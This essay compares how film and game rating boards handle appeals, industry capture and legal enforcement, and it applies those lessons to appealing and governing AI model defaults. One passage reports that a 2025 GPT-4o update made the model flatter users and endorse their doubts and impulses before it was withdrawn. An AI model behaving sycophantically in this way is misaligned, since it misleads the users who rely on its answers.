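In 2007, the ESRB rated Rockstar's *Manhunt 2* Adults Only, and the main console makers don't allow games with that rating on their machines. In GamesRadar's *Manhunt 2 rated by ESRB*, ESRB president Patricia Vance explained that the board normally waits 30 days before publishing a rating so that the publisher can consider changing the game or appealing. Rockstar changed the game and got a Mature rating. When media watchdog groups then called for an investigation, Vance replied that publishers submit their games in confidence and that the board could not reveal specific details of what it had reviewed, according to Shacknews' *ESRB Defends Manhunt 2's New Rating*.

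Revising the game is quick and lets the publisher avoid an appeal it might lose. However, nobody ever decided whether the Adults Only rating had been right. The ESRB would have had to defend that rating in an appeal, but when the publisher resubmitted the game, the board only had to rate the new version.

### PEGI's case list and *Balatro*

A publisher that disagrees with PEGI's administrators can appeal to the PEGI Complaints Board, whose decision is final. Consumers can complain to the same board, and PEGI's code doesn't stop them from asking for a stricter rating. A small panel from the board hears each case.

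PEGI's published list has 37 cases about ratings between 2004 and 2022:

| Period | Rating upheld | Rating lowered | Rating raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2014 | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| 2015–2022 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The panel lowered the rating in 41% of the cases, close to the success rate at CARA. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because PEGI's list mixes publishers' appeals with other disputes and often doesn't record who brought the case. All five increases raised a game's rating to 12. The most recent was for *Stardew Valley*, a farming game raised from 7 to 12 in 2020 after a review found casino games that PEGI had not known about. American parents have no equivalent way to get a film's rating raised.

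Two rating reductions in 2025 resulted from a dispute over gambling. PEGI had kept *80 Days* and *Overboard!* at 18 in 2022 for teaching a casino game. It applied the same criterion to *Balatro*, a 2024 card game in which players score points by forming poker hands and use magical jokers to change the rules, but can't bet real money. Push Square's *PEGI Won't Budge on Balatro's Ridiculously Bloated European Age Rating* (2024) reports that PEGI changed the rating to 18 shortly after release. The game's solo developer, LocalThunk, contacted PEGI about the rating without success.

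LocalThunk pointed out that *EA Sports FC 25*, a football game that sells random packs of player cards for real money, was rated 3. But PEGI was applying its criteria consistently. As PC Gamer's *PEGI digs its heels in over Balatro's 18 rating* explains, poker, unlike opening packs of football cards, is normally played in casinos. PEGI had also tightened its gambling criterion in 2020 without re-rating all earlier games, so some that contained gambling kept a 12 or a 16.

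In February 2025 the publisher of a special edition of *Balatro* formally appealed the game's PEGI 18 rating and won. *Balatro's contentious PEGI 18 rating has been amended* (Kerr, 2025) reports that the Complaints Board accepted that the game explains poker hands but found "mitigating fantastical elements" that justified a 12. *Luck Be a Landlord*, in which the player works a slot machine to pay the rent, also went from 18 to 12, on the grounds that it teaches no gambling skills a player could use elsewhere. GamesMarket's *Gambling Mechanics in Games* reports that Germany's USK had already given *Balatro* a 12 in 2024.

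These decisions are hard to reconcile with PEGI's earlier ones. The panel had told the publisher of *Ruined King* that context doesn't count, yet the Complaints Board let a fantasy setting outweigh a criterion that *Balatro* had met. PEGI responded by promising to rewrite the criterion. Its Experts Group would distinguish between kinds of simulated gambling, allowing some at 12 and keeping 18 for typical casino games. More than a year later, the law firm Reed Smith (2026) observed that PEGI did not appear to have published the new version. Until it does, designers can't be sure how fantastical a card game must be to get a 12.

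The appeal also did not resolve LocalThunk's main complaint, because an appeal about *Balatro* could not change another company's rating. LocalThunk was more annoyed by the 3 rating for games that sell random items to children than by the 18 for *Balatro*. PEGI's new minimum of 16 for games with paid random items applies only to new submissions, so a football game already rated 3 keeps that rating unless an update to its content requires a new one.

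### *Manhunt 2* and the R18 videos

An appeal against the BBFC can end in court, because the board's power to keep a video off sale comes from an Act of Parliament. A company whose work the BBFC has refused to rate can ask the board to reconsider, or can appeal within six weeks to the Video Appeals Committee. Goldberg (2007), in *Videogame Refused Rating*, explains that the BBFC set up this independent committee under the Video Recordings Act. The committee overturned the board's 1997 refusal of the driving game *Carmageddon*.

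After the BBFC refused to classify *Manhunt 2* in June 2007, Rockstar took almost the full six weeks allowed to appeal to the Video Appeals Committee. The committee's chairman picks the members who hear each case, according to MCV's *Rockstar finally appeals BBFC's Manhunt ban*. Rockstar also submitted a revised version, which the BBFC refused that October. In December the committee voted four to three that the game should have an 18 certificate.

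The legal argument was about the Act's requirement that the BBFC pay special regard to any harm a video may cause to its viewers or, through their behavior, to society. The committee reasoned that *Manhunt 2* was unlikely to cause actual harm. It also relied on a Home Office minister's statement to Parliament that the board might refuse works with a "devastating effect" on individuals or society. The BBFC asked the High Court to review the decision, and Mr Justice Mitting quashed it in January 2008.

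*British Board of Film Classification v Video Appeals Committee*, a summary from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, gives the judge's two reasons. The committee was wrong to treat the minister's remark as a test, because the minister had only been offering an example. The Act also refers to harm that "may be" caused, so the BBFC did not have to show that the game would hurt anybody. The board and the committee could only consider the expected effects of a game not yet on sale.

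The court sent the case back to the committee, which reconsidered it under the corrected test and again voted four to three for Rockstar. The BBFC still believed the game posed "a real potential harm risk", but its lawyers saw no realistic basis for another challenge. It issued the certificate in March 2008, nine months after first refusing the game.

The court's correction made a refusal easier to justify, but the outcome was the same. The judge had settled which question the committee should ask and left the answer to its seven members, who were almost evenly divided. Rockstar won four of the seven votes (57%), so it would have lost under a two-thirds rule like CARA's. A high threshold is easier to defend when the original decision does little damage. An R rating requires a 16-year-old to bring a parent, whereas the BBFC's refusal stopped every adult in Britain from buying the game legally.

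Rockstar's appeal affected only one game, but earlier appeals changed the rules for the whole of R18, the BBFC's category for pornography. In the late 1990s the board refused an R18 certificate to seven sexually explicit videos, arguing that children might see them at home and be harmed. The committee allowed the distributors' appeals in 1999 because it judged the risk insignificant on the available evidence. The BBFC challenged the decision in the High Court, where Mr Justice Hooper ruled in May 2000 that the committee had been entitled to reach this view. The board then rewrote its guidelines to allow explicit sex between consenting adults at R18.

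### What an appeal against an AI default would involve

Appealing an AI default would mean asking a person or body that can change it to review it. Rewording a request to the chatbot is not an appeal, just as Rockstar's editing of *Manhunt 2* was not an appeal to the ESRB. For most defaults, rewording is enough. Appeals matter more when users can't lift a restriction themselves, as with a hard limit or some settings in a teenager's version of ChatGPT.

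Users have an obvious claim to challenge the answers they receive. Operators have one too, since a single default can affect all their customers. A parent might want to contest a model's treatment of 15-year-olds as too strict or too permissive. Someone who has never used the product could also have a good reason to complain, for example if the model readily writes cruel jokes about them. If a developer copied CARA's rule, only companies could appeal, and only to loosen a default. PEGI's arrangement is a better model because consumers can use it and a rating can move in either direction.

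A right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know there is a decision to appeal. A distributor always learns what rating its film received, but a novelist whose battle scene comes back without blood may assume that the model just writes that way. A developer could list its main content defaults on a settings page, with a link for challenging each one.

The reviewer would then have to find out what the model normally does. Suppose the novelist asks for a scene in which a soldier dies of a stomach wound, and the model refuses. The same request might succeed a minute later, because a model's answers vary, so the reviewer could run it 100 times. Three refusals would probably mean the novelist was unlucky, but 95 would mean the refusal is effectively a rule, whether or not anyone at the company wrote one.

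The reviewer then compares that rule with the behavior document. If the refusal violated the document, the developer needs to fix the model. If the document supports the refusal, the novelist is disputing the document, and the reviewer has to judge whether its policy is reasonable. CARA's test of clear error would work for deciding whether the model followed the document, but not for a challenge to the document, because a rule can't be inconsistent with itself. The R18 appeals were useful partly because the committee could consider whether the risk behind the BBFC's policy was real.

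The remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Giving the novelist a new answer fixes only that conversation. Changing the document or retraining the model helps everyone with the same problem, but may come too late for the novelist's book. PEGI can lower the rating of one card game without altering any other, but retraining a model to write more graphic violence for novelists might also make it more graphic in a history lesson for nine-year-olds. The developer would need to test for that before acting on the appeal. In the meantime, it could publish the decision and tell operators how to adjust the behavior in their own products.

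### Meta's Oversight Board

No reviewer could investigate every refusal of a popular chatbot this carefully. Meta faced a similar problem with posts on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2020 its Oversight Board began hearing appeals. The board's members don't work for Meta, which funds them through a trust. After going through the company's own review, people can appeal if Meta removed their post or left up a post they reported.

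Meta's Oversight Board chooses a few cases that raise wider questions. In 2023 it received roughly 400,000 appeals and published about 50 decisions. Its ruling on an individual post binds Meta, unless complying would break the law. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which the company may reject but has to answer publicly. This split between binding rulings and nonbinding recommendations would suit AI defaults well. A developer could accept binding rulings on whether its model followed the behavior document, and promise to respond to criticism of the document by a fixed date.

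A failed appeal can still improve a rule. In one case before Meta's Oversight Board, a user had complained about a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. In February 2024 the board agreed that Meta could leave the video up. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said, and this video met neither condition. But the board called the rule incoherent and recommended labeling misleading videos however they were made. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a wider range of altered and AI-generated material.

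The board took up AI more directly in July 2024, in two cases about sexually explicit AI-generated images of famous women, one Indian and one American. Meta had removed the image of the American woman but left the other up after a user's report expired without review. The board decided that neither image should be on Meta's platforms. The Indian case reached the board only because the user who reported the image kept appealing, so it would not have been heard under a rule that let only the woman pictured complain.

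In both cases the board was reviewing something a person had posted, which other people could see and report. Normally only the user sees a chatbot's answer to a private question, so an appeals body for AI defaults would depend on users to send in their conversations. Those who had asked about a medical or sexual problem might prefer not to. The body could also test the model directly, as the ESRB plays some games after release to check what the publisher disclosed.

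The Oversight Board also can't stop Meta from changing the rules. In January 2025 the company loosened its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking program in the United States. The board later criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. An AI developer could lose an appeal over its behavior document and then delete the passage it had broken. To guard against this, it could agree in advance to leave a disputed passage unchanged until the appeals body rules, except in an emergency, and to explain any later change that reverses the ruling.

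## How industry influence enters a rating board

A promise to leave a disputed rule alone stops a company from rewriting it to escape an appeal, but companies can also influence the people who decide, often without asking them for anything. Capture is a pattern of decisions that favor the interests of those a body judges over those of the public it serves. One lenient rating isn't capture, because every board makes mistakes and some will happen to favor a studio. Capture doesn't require dishonesty. A rater who hears from studios every week and seldom from parents may sincerely come to see films as the studios do.

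Only a body that is supposed to be independent can be captured. A company that writes and applies the rules for its own products may serve the public badly, but it is openly regulating itself. A captured board needs protection from the industry, for instance through a change in who appoints its chair, while a company that regulates itself needs an outside judge. Rating boards fall somewhere in between, because the industry founded and funds them, but they tell parents that companies don't decide individual ratings.

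### Five channels of influence

The two trade associations behind CARA choose its chair, and the raters serve at the chair's discretion. The chair knows that the job depends on the associations' approval, even if the studios' association never comments on a film. At the BBFC, by contrast, the government designates the people responsible for classifying videos.

All four boards depend on fees from the companies whose work they rate. CARA charges the biggest film companies the most, while the BBFC charges mainly by running time. Fees do the most harm when a company can switch to a more lenient rater, as banks selling mortgage bonds could before the 2008 financial crisis by choosing among credit-rating agencies. American film distributors have no alternative to CARA, so fees probably give them little influence over it.

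**Repeat contact.** According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sex, drugs and bagels* (2019), Joan Graves spent 31 years on CARA's rating board, 19 of them as chair. She got the job after a friend recommended her to the chair at the time. A big studio deals with the same senior raters on film after film, but a new director may meet them only once.

CARA's chair may look at a script or a few scenes before a film is finished and tell the producer what rating to expect. The Motion Picture Association requires the producer to keep this advice confidential, and the raters don't consider it when they rate the film. In Kirby Dick's documentary, Matt Stone, a creator of *South Park*, says that CARA gave him no specific guidance on cutting his low-budget film *Orgazmo* but sent detailed notes when Paramount was releasing the *South Park* film. That is one filmmaker's experience, but because the advice is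 confidential, outsiders can't check whether independents get as much help as studios. The BBFC also advises on unfinished films, and it publishes a note when a distributor makes cuts to get a lower category.

**The wish to keep government out.** In *Not Yet Rated*, Piepenburg (2018) describes how close American cities came to rating films themselves. In spring 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas film ordinance because its terms were too vague, but it didn't object to a city board classifying films by age. Jack Valenti, who set up CARA that autumn, believed as many as forty such boards were ready to start. Unlike the other channels, fear of legislation can make ratings stricter, though it gives a board reason to satisfy legislators more than parents.

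| Channel | CARA | ESRB | PEGI | BBFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Strong: two trade associations choose the chair | Some: the publishers' association founded it, but raters may have no industry ties | Some: publishers share the Management Board with public officials and experts | Weak: the government designates the classifiers of videos |
| Fees | Yes, higher for bigger companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
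| Repeat contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advance advice | Confidential, at the chair's discretion | Publishers can revise a game before its rating is public | The questionnaire lets publishers predict a rating | Yes, with a public note of resulting cuts |
| Keeping government out | Strong in 1968 | Strong in 1993 | Strong now, over paid random items | Weak for videos, which the law already covers |

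### Whether studio films get milder ratings

A channel for influence shows only that influence is possible. Testing whether it affects ratings requires comparing films with similar content from different companies. David Waguespack of the University of Maryland and Olav Sorenson of Yale did this in *The Ratings Game* (2011). According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?*, their sample was 2,404 films. They measured content with scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website for parents. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation*, which used the same scores, explains that the site rates each film from 0 to 10 for sex and nudity, for violence and gore, and for profanity. The highest possible total is 30.

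Among films with the same level of content, those from the association's member companies received milder ratings than those from independent distributors. Films by well-connected producers and directors also received milder ratings, while directors with a history of R-rated films received harsher ones. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (2010), Sorenson says that a film with a moderate score of 12 might be twice as likely to get an R if an independent distributed it. The Yale magazine reports a smaller gap for films on the border between PG-13 and R, where a big studio's film was 26% less likely to get the R. Both figures can be right, because doubling a small chance may add only a few percentage points.

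The ratings matter because children account for about a third of film receipts. In Waguespack and Sorenson's sample, films rated PG or PG-13 earned 76% more than films rated R. Piepenburg cites a similar gap for 2000 to 2011, when films without an age restriction averaged $67 million at the American box office and restricted films averaged $34 million. Studios tend to aim their most expensive films at a wide audience, which explains some of the difference. But even if the rating caused only a fraction of it, a distributor would have a strong reason to want the milder rating.

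Waguespack and Sorenson offer three explanations: the studios' power over the board, the reputation of famous filmmakers, and typecasting, in which raters expect an R from a director who usually gets one. Only the first would amount to capture. The results for directors with a history of R ratings fit typecasting much better than power, because a studio has no reason to want its own director treated harshly. Power would explain the advantage of member companies, but so could reputation, since famous studios have one too. Sorenson speculated that raters might be star-struck or feel pressure to please famous people. CARA could test this by removing logos and credits before a screening, although raters would still recognize the stars.

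Skill may explain part of the gap too. A studio that knows the rules can use one F-word instead of two, or pay for another edit and resubmit the film. Sorenson himself describes the goal as including the most explicit material possible without triggering an R. An independent may not be able to afford the extra edit, or may want an R to show that the film is for adults.

The content scores also omit drug use and mature themes, which CARA considers. If independent films show more drug use, they would look unfairly treated when they weren't. A total score also doesn't show what kind of content a film contains. Kids-in-Mind gives the example of *Glengarry Glen Ross*, which was rated R for very heavy profanity and has no sex, nudity or violence. Such a film can score at most 10 but gets an R under CARA's rule on expletives, while an action film scoring 12 may qualify for a PG-13. The scores could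 instead hide some of the bias against independents. If the website's reviewers score a film more harshly because they know it has an R, independents' R-rated films will look more deserving of the rating.

Sorenson's example shows how hard it is to match films. He considered *Lost in Translation* (rated R) as risqué as Warner Brothers' *Must Love Dogs* (rated PG-13). But Universal owned Focus Features, which released *Lost in Translation*, and CARA's current rules count a member's subsidiary as a member.

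The study is therefore good evidence that studio films get milder ratings for similar measured content, but weak evidence that the studios' power is the reason. Miramax, then an independent, had already argued in court that association members got better ratings for similar material, when it sued in 1990 over the X rating for *Atame!*, in which a former mental patient kidnaps an actress. Miramax lost, though Piepenburg notes that the judge used most of the opinion to criticize the rating system. Famous actors can also help an independent. Coyle (2013) reports in *Motion picture group defends movie ratings system* that the Weinstein Company got the R for *Philomena* reduced to a PG-13 after Judi Dench and Steve Coogan appeared in comic videos protesting it.

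### Looser standards and changing parents

Studios would also gain if CARA gradually loosened its PG-13 standard for all films. In 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of Harvard looked for this "ratings creep" by comparing ratings with content reports from Kids-in-Mind and a similar site, Screen It. They covered films released between 1992 and 2003 (1,906 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson). According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004), violence had increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films.

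The film critic SDG, in *Ratings Creep?*, replied that the sites may have become more thorough over those years. Screen It admitted that it had begun recording religious profanity more carefully. Some standards had also tightened. *Big* got a PG in 1988 despite containing the F-word, which today's rules wouldn't allow. The average PG-13 film can also become more violent without CARA moving the line, if filmmakers make more films that fall just short of an R.

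*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* addresses some of these objections. It uses its own coding of 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that films that would once have been rated R for violence were increasingly rated PG-13, but it found no such change for sex.

The best-known figures are on gun violence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) describes a study of 945 films, half of each year's top 30 from 1950 to 2012. Coders counted five-minute segments in which somebody fired a handheld gun to hurt or kill. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, and in 2012 it exceeded the level in R-rated films. The center's later release, *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films*, describes the same rise as more than a doubling and reports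 that it continued to 2015.

Counting segments does not distinguish a bloodless shootout from a gory one. Under CARA's rules, realistic violence in a PG-13 film is generally neither extreme nor persistent, so a superhero film with many unrealistic shootings can still comply. The count could have tripled without CARA breaking its own rule, though parents might then reasonably object to the rule.

Joan Graves, who ran CARA at the time, told Coyle that its ratings matched parents' standards and that the criticism wasn't coming from parents. CARA promises to reflect parents' current values, so if parents had become more tolerant of violence, looser ratings would be correct. The Motion Picture Association's 2025 survey gives her some support. In it, 77% of parents surveyed agreed that the system does a good job of advising them about violence, and only 35% thought action or fantasy violence inappropriate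 in a PG-13 film. But 63% thought gun violence inappropriate at that rating, though many may not think of the guns in a science-fiction film as "gun violence".

In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (2018), Romer, Jamieson and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by showing parents actual scenes. They assigned 610 parents to watch four 90-second clips of either justified or less justified gun violence, with blood and suffering removed. Even a fairly permissive parent who had already seen the film and had a 14-year-old would consider the justified violence suitable from about age 15 and the unjustified from about 16. CARA has no category between 13 and 17, so such parents would find a PG-13 too lenient and an R too strict.

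Films may also change parents' values. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, 1,000 parents watched a series of short scenes and said how old a viewer should be. Over the series, the age fell from 16.9 to 13.9 for violence and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. A few minutes of clips can't show what years of filmgoing do, and in Romer and colleagues' study parents became more upset as they watched. But if films do make parents more tolerant, a board that follows parents will loosen its standards to the studios' benefit, even if no studio influences a rater. CARA's raters, who watch about three films a day, would be especially exposed to this effect.

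The evidence that CARA became more lenient about violence is fairly strong, but it is harder to say whether this was capture. Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R films with violence as the only listed reason for their rating earned more than others, so the studios had something to gain. However, American parents also worry less about violence than about sex. In the 2025 survey, an average of 45% were very or extremely concerned about the various kinds of violence, compared with 59% for sexual content. A board that faithfully followed parents would therefore also be more lenient about violence than about sex.

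### Loot boxes, 2017 to 2026

The clearest test of industry influence on the games boards is how they treated loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what items they will get. In October 2017, as players complained about loot boxes in several big releases, the ESRB said they weren't gambling because the buyer always receives something. PEGI left the question to national gambling regulators.

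Political pressure soon led the boards to label in-game purchases. In February 2018 Senator Maggie Hassan asked the ESRB to review loot boxes, and within two weeks it announced an "In-Game Purchases" label. The label covered anything a game sold, from a loot box to an extra level. PEGI introduced a similar one later that year. Belgium's gambling regulator had meanwhile found the loot boxes in several games illegal. In April 2020 both boards began telling buyers specifically when purchases included random items, but this still didn't affect a game's age rating.

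Germany's USK began considering loot boxes in its age ratings in January 2023, after a reform of the country's youth protection law. In March 2026, PEGI announced a minimum rating of 16 for games that sell random items. The rule at first applied only to new submissions, but Steininger (2026), in *Paid Random Items*, reports that in October PEGI began raising the ratings of digital-only games already on sale. *EA Sports FC* and *Pokémon Go* moved to 16, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). But *FC 25* is still rated 3, according to Kicevski (2026) in *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16*, although PEGI says that it also sells random items.

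The boards may have taken their 2017 position because they lacked evidence about loot boxes, but PEGI didn't wait for proof of harm before giving an 18 rating to new games that taught casino gambling, while football games that sold random packs for real money kept a 3 rating. Late in 2018 David Zendle and Paul Cairns published a survey of more than 7,000 players, in which those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. The survey couldn't show whether loot boxes caused the problems or attracted people who already had them.

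PEGI also had good reasons for caution, because it had to extend its ratings beyond what a game depicts and needed many countries to agree. The 18 months of committee work explain part of the delay, but the USK acted three years earlier with much the same evidence. The USK's owner is also an industry association, so industry ownership alone can't explain why PEGI was slower, and the German law seems to have made the difference.

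The argument that publishers captured PEGI is based on money and timing. Electronic Arts earned about $1.6 billion in its 2021 financial year from the modes of its sports games that sell random player packs, and publishers sit on PEGI's Management Board. The labels, which cost publishers little, came within months of political pressure, while the higher age ratings took years. Reed Smith suggests that PEGI may partly have wanted to show that self-regulation works before the European Union passes a binding law. But a fully captured board is unlikely to have given one of Europe's biggest games a 16 rating. Industry influence probably explains some of the delay, but it didn't determine the result.

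Governments are still pressing the games industry over loot boxes. New York's attorney general has sued Valve, the company behind *Counter-Strike 2*, claiming that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. On December 4, 2026, the British government told the industry that it must strengthen its loot box protections (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026).

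### When the developer is also the judge

An AI developer writes its defaults, trains a model to follow them and judges whether it does. Most of the channels through which industry influences a rating board also exist inside the company, though "capture" is the wrong word for open self-regulation. Executives hire the people who write the behavior document and can dismiss them. Users and operators pay the company, so a default that keeps people chatting may increase its income. Large operators have a contact at the company to complain to, unlike most worried parents. Product designers hardly need a formal procedure to get advance advice on the rules, because the people who write them are colleagues.

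Commercial signals can override expert judgment without anyone lobbying for it or intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it released the update because tests with a small number of users looked good. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the company gave more weight to a measure of what pleased users in the moment than to its testers' judgment.

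A developer could reduce this risk by letting the staff who check a model against its behavior document delay a release, and having them report to someone who isn't responsible for revenue. Hiring outside evaluators would help more, but it would also make real capture possible. If a developer chooses its evaluator, pays it and controls its access to the model, the evaluator may lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. CARA doesn't face this problem, because studios have no equivalent board to hire instead. AI evaluators compete for work, so fees could influence them much more than they influence any of the four rating boards.

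### Pressure from governments

Governments can also influence defaults, both by making laws and by buying AI. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes. It also objects to an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

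In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also collect documents from the seller, including its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Under the order, a seller that loses a contract for violating the principles may have to pay for removing its model.

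So far, the government has applied the order mainly by requiring disclosure, which is milder than the order's title suggests. But disclosure doesn't settle what counts as neutral, so a developer can't easily predict whether an agency will object to its model's answer on affirmative action. The Dallas film ordinance had a similar weakness, since filmmakers couldn't tell what the city would consider unsuitable for the young. The Supreme Court struck down that ordinance, but a government generally has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what the public may see.

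Formally, the order doesn't apply to the chatbot an ordinary person uses. A developer could train a separate model for the government, but it may be cheaper to change the default for everyone. It is hard to tell whether any developer has done this. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political bias in the autumn of 2025, possibly in response to the order. But the Model Spec had made objectivity a default months before the order, and developers had commercial reasons to avoid seeming partisan.

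Elected officials have a better claim than a company to speak for the public, so pressure from them isn't always improper. In August 2025, after the leak of Meta's chatbot rules, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies not to harm children. The month before, Missouri's attorney general had demanded explanations from four companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Daniels and Sabin's condition of relevance helps distinguish these cases. People of any party can accept protecting children as a reason to change a default, but mainly a politician's own side would accept his dislike of a chatbot's opinion about the president. Chinese law goes further than either, requiring public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

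Users could better judge such pressure if a developer published each change to its behavior document and said whether a government had asked for it. The BBFC does something similar when it publishes notes on cuts, which let viewers see that a distributor made a film milder to get a lower rating.

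## What gives a rating force in law and in the market

Some ratings are only advice, which parents can ignore. Others have force because private gatekeepers, such as cinemas, shops and console makers, refuse to carry unrated works or to sell restricted ones to children. A few are backed by statute, so ignoring them is a crime. One rating can work in all these ways at once. For example, a PEGI 16 rating on a boxed game advises British parents on what to allow at home and legally bars shops from selling the game to anyone under 16. A government can also change AI defaults through what it chooses to buy, without making any default compulsory.

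### Advice and private gatekeepers

In the United States, ratings are legally only advice, but many parents follow them. ESRB's *Ratings* cites a 2025 survey in which 83% of parents whose children play video games knew the ratings and 77% regularly checked them before buying a game.

Cinemas and console makers turn this advice into something closer to a rule. A distributor can release a film unrated, but then has to find cinemas willing to show it. Console game publishers have even less choice, because every console maker requires an ESRB rating. Although the ESRB system is voluntary, a publisher that submits a boxed game is bound by contract to follow the industry's advertising rules, and the ESRB can fine it up to $1 million for breaking them.

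Shops enforce the ratings too. The Federal Trade Commission tested shops by sending in 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games rated Mature. According to the Mercatus Center, 42% of the teenagers succeeded in 2006, 20% in 2008 and 13% in 2011. Shops improved without any law requiring them to refuse a sale. The tests didn't measure how often children download the same games at home.

This kind of enforcement works best when a few companies control access to the market, as console makers do by deciding which games run on their machines. Britain tried a voluntary scheme for videos in 1982, and it failed because nobody had that control. A video recorder would play any cassette. BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act* explains that the major film companies submitted their videos for rating, but the smaller ones, which sold much of the low-budget horror and pornography, didn't have to. The videos that had caused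 alarm stayed on the shelves.

The AI market has gatekeepers for some models but not for others. A developer that offers its model only through its own service and the main app stores depends on gatekeepers, much as a console game publisher does. But if a model's weights are free to download, anyone can run it without going through a store.

### How British law made ratings compulsory

After the voluntary scheme failed, prosecutors drew up a list of videos that might be obscene. They could act only after a video's release, when many copies were already in people's homes, and a conviction in one court didn't stop sales elsewhere. The Video Recordings Act 1984 required every video to be rated before sale, apart from some exempt categories such as sport and music. It became a crime to supply an unrated video, or to supply a rated one to a child below the age on the label. Parliament also applied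 the Act to videos already in circulation, with a final deadline of September 1, 1988.

The Act gave a private body legal power, but Parliament kept some control over its use. A minister chooses who does the rating. In 1994, after the murder of the toddler James Bulger had increased public concern about violent media, Parliament also required the BBFC to consider possible harm from a list of subjects, including violence, illegal drugs and criminal behavior. A court can check the board's decisions against that list, as the High Court did with the appeals committee's decision on *Manhunt 2*.

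On July 30, 2012, the Video Standards Council, whose ratings arm is now the Games Rating Authority, took over responsibility for most games from the BBFC. It applies PEGI's criteria. Trading Standards Wales warns shops that it is illegal to sell a game rated PEGI 12, 16 or 18 to anyone below that age. Pinsent Masons' *New video games age-rating regime comes into force* lists the penalties at the time as up to six months in jail and a £5,000 fine for selling to an underage child, and up to two years and an unlimited fine for supplying a game without its age rating. The Register (2012) reported that the council can also keep a game off sale by refusing to rate it.

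Britain gave PEGI's committees some influence over its criminal law when it adopted PEGI's system. PEGI now rates new games with paid random items at least 16, so a shop assistant who sells a boxed copy of one to a 15-year-old can face prosecution, even if the same game would have been a PEGI 3 a year earlier. PEGI's committees wrote that rule, and Parliament did not vote on it. PEGI's Council includes public officials, but they come from many countries, and British voters can't remove most of them.

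Osborne Clarke's *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe* (2026) describes PEGI as compulsory and legally enforced in Britain and much of the European Union. However, Mondaq's *PEGI ratings for online games* explained in 2016 that underage supply was a criminal offence in Britain only for physical copies. A shop assistant could be jailed for selling a 14-year-old an age-restricted game on disc, but the offence did not cover downloads of the same game.

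Cinema ratings get their force from local councils. In papers for a hearing about a cinema in Longridge, Ribble Valley Borough Council explains that the Licensing Act 2003 requires every cinema's licence to restrict children's admission, following a recommendation from either the classification body or the council itself. According to the BBFC's *Film Licensing*, several councils gave *Spider-Man* a local PG or PG-12 in 2002 after the BBFC had rated it 12, which then barred all younger children.

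South Derbyshire District Council's *Film authorisations* says that a film's distributor or a member of the public may ask the council to change a BBFC rating for local screenings. British parents can therefore ask elected politicians to raise or lower a film's rating.

### Why American courts rejected laws based on private ratings

American legislators have also tried to give private ratings legal force, and courts have stopped them. In 1970, Pennsylvania made it a crime to use a film's rating to advertise it as suitable for families and then show a trailer or anything else alongside it that was unsuitable under the MPAA's standards. A repeat offender could get two years in prison. In one of the earliest challenges to such laws, the MPAA sued the district attorney of Philadelphia to stop him from enforcing it.

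In *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter* (1970), a panel of three federal judges struck the law down as too vague. Legislators had not defined "suitable for family or children's viewing", and the association's ratings couldn't supply a definition because they didn't use those terms. Even an R allowed children to attend with an adult. The judges also found that the association had no defined criteria at the time. Twelve people watched the films and graded them by their own reactions.

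The Pennsylvania law also discouraged the use of ratings, even though it relied on them. It applied only to cinemas that showed rated films, so a cinema could avoid any risk of prosecution by showing unrated ones.

Six weeks later, a federal judge in Wisconsin considered a more direct attempt to give film ratings legal force. The city of Kenosha had banned under-18s from films that the MPAA rated R or X, unless they came with a parent, guardian or spouse. On July 1, 1970, a couple took their children and three of the children's friends to see the R-rated *Woodstock*. The friends' parents had agreed to the outing. A cinema employee turned the young people away because they had no birth certificates to show who their parents were.

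The couple sued, and in *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970) the judge ordered the city to stop enforcing the ban until the case was decided. The city argued that it was classifying films, not censoring them. The judge replied that even a partial restriction on speech can be unconstitutional. Kenosha had in effect let a private association decide what its children could see, and the city admitted that it didn't know what standards the association used, if any.

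Kenosha had written standards of its own, but they applied only if a citizen petitioned a local appeals board, whose members included the chief of police and a representative of the clergy. The judge thought this wrongly put the burden on viewers. Under the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, the censor has to show that a film lacks protection.

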